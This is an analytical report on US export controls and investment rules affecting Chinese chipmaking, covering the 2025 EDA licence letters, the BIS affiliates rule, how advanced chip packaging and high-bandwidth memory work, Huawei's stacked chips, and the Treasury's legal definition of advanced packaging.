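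Cadence disclosed in a securities filing that the licence requirement covered EDA software and technology under 3D991 and 3E991 whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere in the world. BIS cited the risk of military end use. Through the letters, BIS extended a rule meant for military customers to every customer in China, including the Chinese offices of foreign companies. The more advanced programs in 3D006 and 3D992 already needed licences.

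Synopsys learned of the change later than its competitors. On 28 May its chief executive told analysts that the company had received no letter, and Synopsys kept its financial forecast. The letter arrived the next day. Synopsys withdrew the forecast and told staff in China to halt sales and services and stop taking new orders. Siemens EDA also restricted Chinese customers' access. China had provided about 16% of Synopsys's revenue, or around $1 billion, in the previous financial year. Cadence earned about 12% of its 2024 revenue there, or roughly $550 million.

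For many Chinese customers, the immediate effect of the licence requirement was much the same as a ban. Suppliers could apply for permission, but an application can take months, and customers need support every day. Suppliers also faced penalties if they misjudged what they could still provide.

American and Chinese negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June and agreed on a framework for carrying out the Geneva deal. China would approve exports of rare earths, and the United States would remove some of its recent restrictions. On 2 July BIS told all three EDA suppliers that it had withdrawn the requirement, effective immediately, and the suppliers began restoring access. The older controls on gate-all-around software, advanced-node designs and listed customers stayed in place.

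### A security measure or a bargaining move

The letters had a reasonable security justification. EDA software helps engineers design chips for weapons and military computers, and the NUDT sales show that a Chinese military buyer could buy it under another name. BIS had argued in December 2024 that China's "Military-Civil Fusion" policy was meant to remove barriers between civilian companies and the armed forces. If the policy works as BIS described, a supplier cannot easily separate safe customers from dangerous ones. Requiring a licence for sales to all of China would let the government check each one.

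Concern about diversion to military use does not easily explain the timing or the withdrawal. BIS imposed the requirement less than two weeks after a trade truce, during a dispute about rare earths, and withdrew it about six weeks later, after the dispute eased. Nobody had announced a new safeguard against military use in the meantime. BIS also restored the previous rules in full, when it could have exempted low-risk customers or older tools and kept the rest of the requirement.

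At about the same time, BIS required licences for shipments to China of ethane, a gas that Chinese factories mostly turn into plastics, also because of a risk of military end use. It lifted that requirement on 2 July as well. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said during the London talks that the United States had imposed a number of measures when rare earths were not arriving, and that people should expect those measures to come off once the rare earths arrived.

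Lutnick's statement comes close to official confirmation that the restrictions were leverage. Some officials may also have wanted them for security reasons, and BIS did not publish the letters or its internal reasoning. But bargaining explains when the restrictions began, how broadly they applied and why they ended so completely, while the security argument mainly explains why BIS had a legal basis for them.

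The restriction seems to have helped as leverage, although it was one of several measures and its separate effect can't be isolated. The result did not last long. On 9 October China announced much broader restrictions on rare earths, and the next day President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November. Trump did not define critical software, which could have included EDA tools but also operating systems or business software, and controls on those would have affected far more Chinese companies. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* reports that China suspended its new restrictions after Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. The software controls never took effect.

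### The affiliates rule

The same negotiations affected another control that EDA suppliers would have to apply. At the end of September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to foreign companies owned 50% or more by listed parties. Until then, a subsidiary that BIS had not named could generally buy items that its listed parent could not, so a listed chip company could lose access to EDA software while its design subsidiary kept its contract.

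The rule adds together the shares of different listed owners. Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, gives the example of a firm in which one listed company owns 35% and another owns 15%. Their shares total 50%, so the firm is restricted. If that firm owns half of a fourth company, the fourth company is also restricted, because the rule calculates ownership separately at each level. This applies even though the two listed companies have an indirect economic interest of only 25% in the fourth. The rule also covers companies owned by parties on BIS's list of military end users and by some parties under Treasury sanctions. It does not restrict an unlisted parent just because its subsidiary is listed.

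This would require an EDA company to check who owns each Chinese customer before sending software, updates or a new key. If the company knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot establish how much, it must get a licence first. Chinese chip start-ups often have many shareholders, including investment funds whose own owners are hard to trace, so some ordinary renewals could need a licence.

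BIS enforced the rule for only about six weeks before suspending it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of the trade deal. Egan, Fisch and colleagues warned in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) that the rule would return automatically in November 2026 unless BIS acted again. A few days before the deadline, BIS postponed the rule until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

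That document gives no policy reason for the extra two months, but according to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September and linked it to efforts to reach a broader agreement with China. China announced its own two-month extensions on 9 November, covering tariffs, port fees and measures against American companies, as Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* for the state-run Global Times.

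As of early December 2026, an EDA supplier may therefore sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company if no other control applies. It may not sell to a subsidiary that acts as a front for its parent, and BIS encourages suppliers to take extra care that the software does not reach the parent. The ownership test will return on 10 January 2027 unless BIS postpones the affiliates rule again or replaces it.

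## How advanced packaging works and what it can replace

SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its dies hold fewer transistors per square millimetre than TSMC's. A Chinese design house can make up part of the difference by putting more dies in each package, if data can move between them quickly enough. Conventional packages have too few connections between dies to move data that fast.

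### From wires to dense connections

In wire bonding, the oldest of the common methods, a machine glues the die face up onto a metal frame or small circuit board. It then attaches fine metal wires from pads near the die's edge to contacts around the die. Manufacturers still package most simple chips this way because it costs little. But the edges have room for a limited number of pads, and a wire more than a millimetre long carries fast signals poorly.

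Most processors use flip-chip packaging. The manufacturer covers the whole face of the die with solder bumps, turns it over and melts the bumps onto a substrate, a small circuit board made of resin and copper. The bumps are about 130 micrometres apart (a micrometre, or µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre), so a large die can have tens of thousands of connections, most of which carry power. Even the narrowest wires in the substrate are several micrometres wide, which limits how many can run between two neighbouring dies.

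In 2.5D assembly, a silicon interposer sits between the dies and the substrate. Foundries make the interposer with the same kind of machines they use for chips, so its wires can be less than a micrometre wide. *ATMPlace* (2025), which presents a method for positioning dies, describes the usual structure. Small solder joints called microbumps connect each die to the wiring on top of the interposer. Through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power and outside signals down through the silicon, and larger solder bumps connect its underside to the substrate. In 3D assembly, a signal can pass straight from one die to the next.

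Closer spacing makes a large difference, because halving the distance between connections in both directions fits four times as many into the same area.

| Connection | Typical spacing | Connections per mm² | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-chip solder bump | 130 µm | About 60 | Die or interposer to substrate |
| Microbump | 40 µm | About 600 | Die to interposer; layers of high-bandwidth memory |
| Hybrid bond | 10 µm | 10,000 | Stacked dies in leading logic chips |
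| Hybrid bond, finest in a phone processor | 1.5 µm | About 440,000 | Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro (2026) |

### Making a through-silicon via

A TSV starts as a hole that stops partway through the wafer. To keep the walls nearly vertical, an etching machine alternates between a gas that removes silicon and one that coats the walls with a protective film. In the process *Research of Vertical via Based on Silicon, Ceramic and Glass* describes, sulphur hexafluoride removes the silicon. The holes are deep for their width. *The impact of sidewall copper grain condition on thermo-mechanical behaviors of TSVs* describes one set of samples 110 µm deep and 12 µm wide.

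The factory then lines the hole with an insulating layer to separate the copper from the silicon, which conducts some electricity. This layer was about 0.64 µm thick in those samples. A barrier of tantalum or a similar metal keeps copper atoms from drifting into the silicon, where they would damage transistors. A thin copper "seed" layer goes on top, and an electroplating bath fills the rest of the hole with copper. If the copper closes the opening before the bottom is full, it traps a void that weakens or breaks the connection.

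Polishing removes the excess copper from the surface. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in *Double-Sided Fabrication of Low-Leakage-Current Through-Silicon Vias* that this step can contaminate the wafer with copper. They propose etching the hole all the way through and coating it from both sides, which avoids the problem and takes fewer steps.

In the usual process, the bottom of the copper is still buried in the silicon. Technicians glue the wafer face down to a carrier, often made of glass, then grind and polish the back until the copper ends appear, as *Fabrication and Electrical Characterization of High Aspect Ratio Through-Silicon Vias* describes. A new 300 mm wafer is about 775 µm thick, so exposing a via 110 µm deep means removing more than 80% of the silicon. The carrier keeps the thinned wafer from curling or cracking. The factory then adds insulation and metal pads to the back.

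TSVs also take up space that circuits could use. The copper in them expands more than silicon when heated, which strains the nearby transistors, so designers leave a gap around each via. The Kirin 9050 Pro has about 80,000 TSVs, and the gaps take up about 8% of the usable area of its lower die. These figures come from a laboratory teardown by the video channel Geekerwan, summarised in Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (2026).

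### Building an interposer

Most interposers are "passive", meaning they contain TSVs and a few layers of wiring but no transistors. A factory with older machines can make such wiring. The main difficulty is making interposers large enough. A lithography machine exposes at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) at a time, an area the industry calls a reticle and TSMC rounds to about 830 mm². An interposer for a large processor and its memory has to be several times bigger, so the foundry exposes neighbouring areas separately and joins the wires where they meet.

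The best-known 2.5D technology is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which Nvidia uses for its AI processors. Over about ten years, TSMC enlarged its silicon interposers from one reticle to 3.3. It has since shifted development to CoWoS-L, which uses small pieces of silicon set in a moulded layer instead of one large sheet. TrendForce reported that by August 2026 TSMC was making 5.5-reticle packages in volume, with yields consistently above 98%. TSMC plans to produce a 14-reticle package in 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory.

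Intel's EMIB technology embeds small silicon bridges in the organic substrate instead of using a full interposer, providing dense wiring only where two dies meet, as *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) explains. This saves silicon, but Focus Taiwan reported that the newest version yields only about 90%.

A larger package also doesn't let every die connect directly to every other. Connections over a bridge or passive interposer can be at most 2 to 4 mm long, according to *PlaceIT* (2025), a study of how to arrange dies and the links between them. Data for a more distant die has to pass through the dies in between. An "active" interposer contains transistors that can boost the signal, but it costs more.

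### Microbumps and hybrid bonds

A microbump is a short copper pillar with a cap of solder. A machine lines up the two parts to be joined and heats them until the solder melts and bonds them. Resin then fills the gap between them. As the bumps get closer together, the molten solder is more likely to spread sideways and connect neighbouring bumps.

Hybrid bonding uses no solder. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (Tingbo He, 2026) describes Huawei's process, in which the factory aligns two very flat surfaces, each with copper pads set in silicon oxide, and presses them together. Heating bonds the oxide layers and makes the copper pads expand and fuse. AMD has sold processors with hybrid-bonded cache memory, called 3D V-Cache, since 2022. According to He, the connections are about 10 µm apart in leading commercial logic chips and 1.5 µm apart in Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro. The Kirin has about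 50 million of them, but only 10 to 15% carry signals. *YAP+* (2025) cites laboratory work that reached spacings of 400 nanometres.

Manufacturers can bond individual dies to a wafer or bond two whole wafers together. Machines can place individual dies with an accuracy of roughly a micrometre. Manufacturers can align whole wafers more precisely, which is why Huawei chose wafer bonding. But wafer bonding joins every die to the die opposite it, even if one is faulty, whereas manufacturers who bond individual dies can test them first and discard the bad ones.

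### Stacking high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) combines most of these techniques. The manufacturer makes memory dies with TSVs, grinds them down to a few tens of micrometres and uses microbumps to join eight, twelve or sixteen of them in a stack on a base die, which handles communication with the processor. Each added layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve joints succeeds 99% of the time, about 11% of stacks fail, even when every die is good.

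An HBM3 stack, the generation used in Nvidia's H100 processor of 2022, has 1,024 data connections, each of which can carry 6.4 gigabits a second. Eight bits make a byte, so its bandwidth is:

1,024 × 6.4 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 819.2 GB/s

An ordinary DDR5 memory module can run at the same speed per connection as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it has only 64 data connections, so it delivers 51.2 GB/s. HBM is sixteen times faster because it has sixteen times as many connections. Engineers need dense wiring to run thousands of these connections into one processor.

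Stacks have become faster and wider since then. HBM3E reaches about 1.2 TB/s per stack. The HBM4 standard, published in April 2025, doubles the number of connections to 2,048 and runs each at 8 Gb/s, for a total of about 2 TB/s. Some products exceed that. Nvidia's Rubin processor has a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s, up from 8 TB/s in its predecessor, Blackwell, according to the research group Epoch AI. Both use eight stacks, so each stack supplies 2.75 TB/s in Rubin and 1 TB/s in Blackwell.

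Language models need this bandwidth because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, it must read 70 GB per token. Huawei's two Ascend 950 chips show how much memory matters, because they use the same compute die with different memory. The 950PR has a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, enough to read that model about 23 times a second, while the 950DT has 4 TB/s, enough for about 57. Both can produce more tokens in total by serving many users with each reading, but the ratio between their outputs stays about the same as long as memory is the limit.

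Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses memory closer to the kind in phones than to true HBM, because HBM is scarce in China. Huawei recommends the chip for processing a user's prompt, a stage that requires more calculation for each byte read.

### How smaller dies save silicon

Splitting a processor into smaller dies also reduces waste. Dust particles and faults in the process leave defects scattered over the wafer, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is:

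Y = exp(−A × D)

Here A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. A processor that needs 8 cm² of silicon could be one die or four chiplets of 2 cm² each. At 0.2 defects per cm², the large die yields exp(−1.6), or about 20%, and each chiplet yields exp(−0.4), or about 67%.

To get one good die, the foundry has to make 1/Y dies on average, which takes A/Y of silicon. One good 8 cm² die therefore uses 8 ÷ 0.20, or about 40 cm² of silicon. Four good 2 cm² chiplets use 4 × 2 ÷ 0.67, or about 12 cm².

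| Defects per cm² | Yield of one 8 cm² die | Silicon per good processor | Yield of a 2 cm² chiplet | Silicon per good processor (four chiplets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 40 cm² | 67% | 12 cm² |
| 0.5 | 2% | 437 cm² | 37% | 22 cm² |

Chiplets reduce the silicon needed per working processor by a factor of about 3.3 at the lower defect density and 20 at the higher one, so they help most when the manufacturing process produces many defects. A wafer holds about sixty of the large dies. At 0.5 defects per cm², only one of them would work on average, while the same wafer cut into chiplets would supply about 28 complete processors. A foundry that cannot use the best machines has to expose each layer several times, which creates more chances for defects.

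The saving depends on testing the chiplets before assembly. If a factory joined four untested chiplets, all four would work only 0.67⁴, or 20%, of the time, the same as for the single large die. Wafer-to-wafer bonding has this problem because the factory cannot choose which dies to pair. Epoch AI gives the example of an earlier Huawei phone processor of 137 mm². Assuming a 70% yield, about half of two-die stacks of that size would work. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would yield 12%, and fewer than 2% of two-die stacks would work, even if the bonding never failed.

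Assembly reduces the saving further. The circuits that connect the chiplets take up space, so each chiplet might need 2.2 cm² instead of 2. At the lower defect density, this raises the silicon per processor from 12 to about 14 cm². If one package in ten then fails, the figure rises to about 15 cm², well below the 40 cm² for a single die. A failed package also wastes its memory. A large processor may carry eight HBM stacks, so a small drop in packaging yield can cost more than the extra silicon.

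The formula also underestimates how many large dies are usable. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and designers include spare circuits so that they can switch off a faulty part and still sell the die. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that Huawei grades both its compute dies and its memory stacks, and pairs weaker memory with weaker compute. Nvidia grades only the compute dies. Huawei's practice suggests that both kinds of component often fall short of the full specification.

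Designers must split any chip larger than 858 mm² into multiple dies, because a lithography machine cannot expose a larger die in one step. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two dies of nearly the maximum size, which is economical only because TSMC's process has few defects. Huawei has moved to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its leading AI processor in 2025, had two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to improve yield, because the newer chip relies much more on SMIC. At the defect density in Epoch's phone example, the smaller die size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%.

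### What packaging cannot replace

Packaging adds silicon to a product but leaves the transistors unchanged. SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits about 224 million, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese company therefore needs about twice the area to match the transistor count of one TSMC die, which takes more wafers from a foundry with a limited number of machines. Nvidia also uses advanced packaging, so if it and the Chinese company both double the number of dies, the relative gap stays the same.

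Packaging has a harder time making up for the higher energy use of older chips. TSMC advertised its 5 nm process as using 30% less power than its 7 nm process at the same speed, and its first 3 nm process as using another 25 to 30% less. By these figures, a 3 nm circuit needs about half the energy of a 7 nm circuit for the same operation. Joining two 7 nm dies doubles the work they can do, but also the power they use. A data centre full of such chips needs more electricity and cooling than one full of 3 nm chips for the same amount of computing.

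Designers can recover some of this energy by using more silicon. A circuit that runs more slowly can use a lower voltage, so many slow circuits can do the work of a few fast ones with less energy. This approach requires more good dies and works only for tasks that divide easily into parallel parts.

Heat limits how closely dies can be packed. In 2.5D assembly, each die can pass heat directly to a cooler above it, but in a stack, heat from the lower die has to travel through the upper one. The problem is worse with memory, which loses data faster when hot. Phone processors use perhaps 10 watts, whereas AI processors use hundreds, so a stack that works in a phone may overheat in a server.

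2.5D assembly also limits the links between a processor and its memory, because they must cross the edge of the die. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter, so the number of calculating circuits grows faster than the room for links to memory. Bonding memory directly above or below the processor would remove this constraint, since connections could cover the whole face of the die, but it would put the memory closer to the main source of heat.

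Logic is also harder to stack than memory because its circuits need irregular wiring, while a memory die repeats the same cell in a regular grid. *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic* (2026) examined designs with four layers of transistors and found that the extra wiring and poorer use of transistors cancelled out the expected gain. That technique builds the layers within individual circuits instead of bonding finished dies, so the result doesn't rule out two-die stacks like Huawei's. It does show why a stack's transistor count can overstate its performance.

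Finally, a packaging plant cannot make up for a shortage of working compute dies or turn ordinary memory into HBM. The supply of HBM is already the main limit on how many AI processors Huawei can make.

### Can older processes match newer ones?

Huawei's recent products offer the best test of the claim that packaging lets a company using older manufacturing processes match chips made on newer ones. The Ascend 950's two dies have a total area of about 800 mm², and Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a single die of 814 mm², so the two have almost the same amount of logic silicon. Epoch AI puts the 950DT's rated 8-bit arithmetic throughput at about half the H100's, with similar memory bandwidth. Packaging therefore let Huawei match the H100's memory bandwidth but not its computing power.

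The 910C came closer, with about four-fifths of the H100's rated throughput at 16-bit precision, but it needed over 60% more logic silicon, and many of its dies reportedly came from TSMC. The gap with current products is much wider. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell processor, is rated at 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 2 quadrillion for the Ascend 950. The B300 has about twice the logic area, so its rated throughput per square millimetre is about 3.4 times that of the Ascend 950. That difference reflects clock speed, power and circuit design as well as the manufacturing process. Rated figures also do not show how well the processors perform on real work.

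Huawei's phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, is a stronger case for packaging. Using a technique Huawei calls LogicFolding, engineers divide each major block between two bonded dies so that signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one. In the fastest processor core, for example, most of the calculating circuits are on the upper die and the cache is below them. The upper die apparently uses SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one the older N+2, although neither company has confirmed this.

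He reports that at equal performance the new chip's graphics processor uses 58% less power than that of its single-layer predecessor, the Kirin 9030 Pro. The neural processing unit (NPU), which runs AI models, uses 66% less. These are Huawei's own measurements, but Geekerwan's tests support the general result. In those tests, the main processor used over 30% less power at the same clock speed, without a new process generation or a major redesign, according to 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the tests.

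Much of the NPU's saving comes from using more silicon. Huawei lowered its voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, which by itself would cut switching power by about 58%. The company could do this because the new NPU has four large cores instead of one large and two small, which lets it run at a much lower clock speed. He also reports that power per square millimetre fell by 73%, more than total power did. Together, the two figures imply that the NPU now covers about a quarter more area than before, on two layers. A larger single-layer NPU could have achieved part of the same saving.

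Huawei says its transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre, close to TSMC's first 3 nm process, but it counts the transistors on both dies against the area of one. Divided by the area of both dies, the density is about 119 million, lower than that of the single-layer predecessor. By Huawei's method, AMD's MI450X, an AI processor that also stacks two logic dies, would reach about 460 million, according to a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis summarised in TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*.

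Geekerwan's benchmark scores show where the extra silicon helps:

| Processor | Single-core score | Multi-core score |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei, 2025) | 1,596 | 6,802 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro (Huawei, 2026) | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| A17 Pro (Apple, 2023) | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| A19 Pro (Apple, 2025) | 3,421 | 10,099 |

With all cores working, Huawei's chip is 5% faster than Apple's A17 Pro, which TSMC makes on a 3 nm process, but with one core it is a third slower. The benchmark had not been adapted to Huawei's operating system, and the site estimated that the chip's true performance was 10 to 15% higher, which would still leave its single core well behind. A single core working through a sequence of instructions cannot divide the job among extra circuits, so it needs fast transistors. He acknowledges this limit and says that improving the fastest core will take another three to five years.

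The investment research firm Bernstein estimated that the new chip had cut Huawei's lag behind Apple from about four years to three, according to 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026). Bernstein also warned that yield and heat remained problems for mass production.

AI calculations are easy to split into parts, so in principle they should benefit more from stacking than a phone's main processor does. But it is hard to make the stack large enough and keep it cool. Even the phone chip uses more power per square millimetre than its predecessor when its main blocks run at full speed, and operators of AI processors want to run them close to full speed most of the time. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend processor until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic dies in 2028, using a 1.6 nm-class process from TSMC.

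## How US law defines advanced packaging

Whether an American may invest in a Chinese packaging company usually depends on whether the company does advanced packaging. The Treasury defines that term in one sentence, which contains no numbers (31 CFR 850.201). The export rules, by contrast, include a test of more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (TSVs) per memory die, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

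### What the words mean

The Treasury Department's *Advanced packaging* (2024) defines the term as packaging integrated circuits in a way that supports their 2.5D or 3D assembly. It gives the example of directly attaching one or more dies or wafers using through-silicon vias, die or wafer bonding, heterogeneous integration, or "other advanced methods ...".

Under section 850.218, to "package" a chip is to assemble parts such as the die, a metal frame and a substrate to protect the device and connect it electrically. The Treasury Department's *Package* (2024) refers to connections "between different parts of the die", even though the rule is about joining several dies. Taken literally, this wording would leave section 850.201 with almost nothing to cover. Singular terms in these regulations include the plural where appropriate, which makes a looser reading easier.

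The main test is whether the packaging "supports" 2.5D or 3D assembly, but the regulations do not define "supports", "2.5D", "3D" or "integrated circuit". On a narrow reading, a company does advanced packaging only if it joins the dies itself. On a wider reading, it also does so if its work makes the joining possible. If one plant thins memory wafers, exposes their TSVs and adds microbumps, and another plant stacks the dies, the narrow reading covers only the second plant and the wider reading covers both. The wider reading seems closer to the text, since the Treasury could have written "performs" instead of "supports".

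Even the wider reading may not cover a company that makes only passive interposers. Such a company assembles nothing, so it is hard to say that it packages chips. It may not fabricate them either, because the Treasury's 2023 draft described fabrication as forming devices such as transistors and diodes on a wafer, and a passive interposer has no transistors.

The methods after "such as" are examples, and the list ends with "other advanced methods", so a package can qualify without TSVs. But using a listed method isn't enough by itself. Some single-die chips, for example, have TSVs that only bring their contacts round to the back, and aren't assembled with another circuit in 2.5D or 3D.

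Heterogeneous integration is the least helpful example in the Treasury's definition. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) describes it as using advanced packaging to combine components designed and made separately, each with the most suitable process. If the Treasury meant the same thing, its definition is partly circular, because it explains advanced packaging with an example that is itself defined by advanced packaging. "Other advanced methods" has a similar problem. An investor still has to ask whether a product involves 2.5D or 3D assembly to know whether it qualifies.

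### How the Treasury arrived at this wording

The original definition was much narrower. In August 2023 the Treasury Department (2023) published an advance notice, an early outline that an agency releases for comment before drafting a rule. The notice covered packaging that supports "three-dimensional integration" "using silicon vias or through mold vias". A through-mould via is a vertical connection through the resin around a die. The vias were required because the notice did not introduce them as examples with "such as". It also did not mention 2.5D assembly.

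Several important techniques would have fallen outside that draft or been doubtful cases. Intel's silicon bridges connect dies that lie side by side, so they do not provide 3D integration. Two dies bonded face to face are a 3D stack, but the connections between them need no vias through silicon or resin. It was unclear whether the draft covered a processor on a silicon interposer, because the interposer contains through-silicon vias but the dies on it are not stacked.

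In the same notice, the Treasury asked how it could make its chip definitions clearer or "close any loopholes", and whether it should borrow definitions from other US rules or from industry. It received 60 letters about the whole programme. Commenters generally asked for clearer terms and closer alignment with other government programmes.

The July 2024 proposal introduced the current wording. It added 2.5D assembly and made vias an example rather than a requirement, alongside bonding and heterogeneous integration. It no longer listed through-mould vias, although they could still count as another advanced method. The proposal also extended the planned investment bans to developers of software for designing advanced packaging and of equipment for producing it in high volume.

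The Treasury Department did not explain the new wording in its discussion of the proposed definitions, which began with the next term, "AI system". Judging from the change itself, the Treasury probably reworded the definition because the via condition left it unclear whether the ban covered AI processors on interposers, and it wanted them covered.

A comparison of the two texts by the law firm WilmerHale shows that the definition did not change again before the Treasury Department issued the final rule on 28 October 2024. The department had received more than 40 letters in the meantime. It stated that the provisions it did not discuss had drawn no substantive comments, and it again did not discuss section 850.201, so apparently nobody had seriously challenged the definition.

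Commenters objected to the bans that depend on this definition. Some asked the Treasury to let Americans invest in all kinds of chip companies, including those that package advanced chips, as long as the investors reported the deals. One argued that a ban could stop American companies from diversifying their supply chains by investing in non-American firms with operations in China. The Treasury kept the bans, replying that its criteria covered activities that pose an acute threat to national security, and that existing exceptions or a national interest exemption could allow some deals.

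The Treasury can now revise the definition. Under the COINS Act of December 2025, only "advanced" semiconductor technology belongs in the prohibited category, according to JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*. The statute also lets the Treasury amend or end existing requirements, as Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) explains. In its October 2026 proposal, the Treasury plans to keep certain current definitions where they are consistent with the statute. The current regulations would still apply to activities that took place while they were in force, so section 850.201 will matter for past deals whatever wording the Treasury adopts.

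### Applying the definition to real products

The definition names no products. The table below gives readings of its text, not Treasury rulings, and compares them with the 2023 draft.

| Product | Current definition | 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI processor and memory on a silicon interposer | Clearly in | Uncertain |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack | Clearly in | Clearly in |
| Fan-out package with one die | Clearly out | Clearly out |
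| Fan-out package with several dies and no vias | Uncertain | Out |
| Stacked camera sensor | Probably in | In if vias join the layers |
| 3D flash memory made from two bonded wafers | Probably in | In if vias join the wafers |
| Two dies side by side on an ordinary substrate | Probably out | Out |

HBM and the AI processor are the easy cases, because they are the standard examples of 3D and 2.5D assembly.

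In fan-out packaging, the manufacturer embeds a die in resin and builds thin layers of wiring across both, so that the contacts can spread beyond the die's edges. If the package has only one die, there is no other circuit to assemble it with. The wiring layers can also connect several dies, much as an interposer would, but usually with coarser wires. The regulations do not specify how fine the wires must be, or whether the connecting layer must contain silicon. A test based on silicon would be awkward to apply to TSMC's CoWoS-L, whose connecting layer is only partly silicon. The word "supports" is a reason to include a fan-out package whose wiring is dense enough to do an interposer's job, but an investor could reasonably argue against including it.

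In some phones, the manufacturer mounts a finished memory package on top of a fan-out package that contains the processor, often with vertical connections through the resin (through-mould vias). This is arguably 3D assembly, because the circuits are on top of one another. The 2023 draft mentions through-mould vias, which suggests that the Treasury had at least considered stacks of this kind.

A stacked camera sensor has one layer of light-sensitive pixels and another of circuits that process the image. Manufacturers joined the layers with TSVs in early versions and have since moved to hybrid bonding. Both methods are on the Treasury's list, and the product is plainly a stack. Manufacturers bond whole wafers before cutting them up, which looks more like fabrication than packaging. This is the best argument for excluding the sensor, but it is weak because the Treasury gives "wafer bonding"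 as an example.

"3D" has two meanings in flash memory. In ordinary 3D flash, the factory builds many layers of memory cells on a single wafer, so it does not assemble separate circuits. The Chinese company YMTC makes the cells on one wafer and most of the control circuits on another, then bonds the two. A lawyer could argue that YMTC is completing one integrated circuit, not assembling two, because neither wafer works alone. That argument would also exclude Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, whose main blocks are divided between two bonded dies, from the definition of advanced packaging. The Treasury is very unlikely to have wanted a definition that leaves out one of China's most advanced packages.

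The classification matters less for the most advanced flash memory, because the 2023 notice proposed a separate ban on investing in companies that fabricate flash with 128 layers or more. The packaging definition would mainly matter for bonded products with fewer layers.

Two dies on an ordinary substrate do not seem to count as 2.5D or 3D packaging, because they have no dense connecting layer between them and are not stacked. AMD built its 2017 server processors this way, with four dies in each package. If this design counted as 2.5D, almost every package with more than one die would be advanced. The answer is less certain when the dies come from different manufacturing processes, because the product could then qualify as heterogeneous integration. The better reading is that heterogeneous integration is one way to support 2.5D or 3D assembly, so the term does not cover packages that use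 neither.

### Why the definition is broad, and what that costs

A definition based on function is hard to design around. Nvidia got around BIS's first limits on AI chips by slowing the links between chips, but section 850.201 sets no numerical threshold for a company to stay below. A list of methods would go out of date because packaging methods change quickly. TSMC and Intel, for example, developed alternatives to the full silicon interposer for commercial reasons. Under the 2023 draft, a Chinese packaging company could have escaped the ban by choosing a method without vias.

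The drawback of this definition is that it applies regardless of what the finished chip can do. The Treasury bans investment in chip designers only if their products reach performance thresholds set by BIS, and in chip fabricators only if they use specified advanced processes or materials, but it sets no such threshold for packaging. A camera sensor, for example, performs far below an AI processor, and its circuits are often made with an older process. An American could therefore invest in a Chinese company that designed or fabricated such sensors, though they would have to report the deal, but probably could not invest in one that bonded the sensors' layers together.

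The Treasury's answers to commenters address this objection only in general terms. It refused to separate civilian from military products in its list of bans. It also said its thresholds might differ from those in export rules, because the investment programme has different aims and may need to reach technologies further "upstream". It added an exemption for companies that adapt another firm's AI model for certain internal uses, but no similar one for packaging. Its reasoning supports a wide definition, since bonding skills learned on camera sensors could help a company stack processors. But the Treasury did not make that argument, and how useful those skills are would depend on the product.

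Investors also have to interpret the definition on their own. An exporter who is unsure about a product can ask BIS to classify it or apply for a licence, but the Treasury does not review deals case by case and expects to grant exemptions only in exceptional circumstances. It also declined to set a minimum level of activity for a company to fall under the rules, arguing that a small business line can still matter for national security. A single advanced packaging line may therefore bring a large company under the rules.

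The Treasury's main reply to complaints about uncertainty was that investors must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". They can question the company, look for public information and seek contractual assurances. An investor who does this and still does not learn a relevant fact has not broken the rule. This helps if a Chinese company hides a bonding line. It probably does not help an investor who knows how a fan-out package works but wrongly concludes that it isn't 2.5D, because that mistake is about the law, not the facts. The Treasury declined one commenter's request to protect investors who relied in good faith on a reasonable interpretation of the rules.

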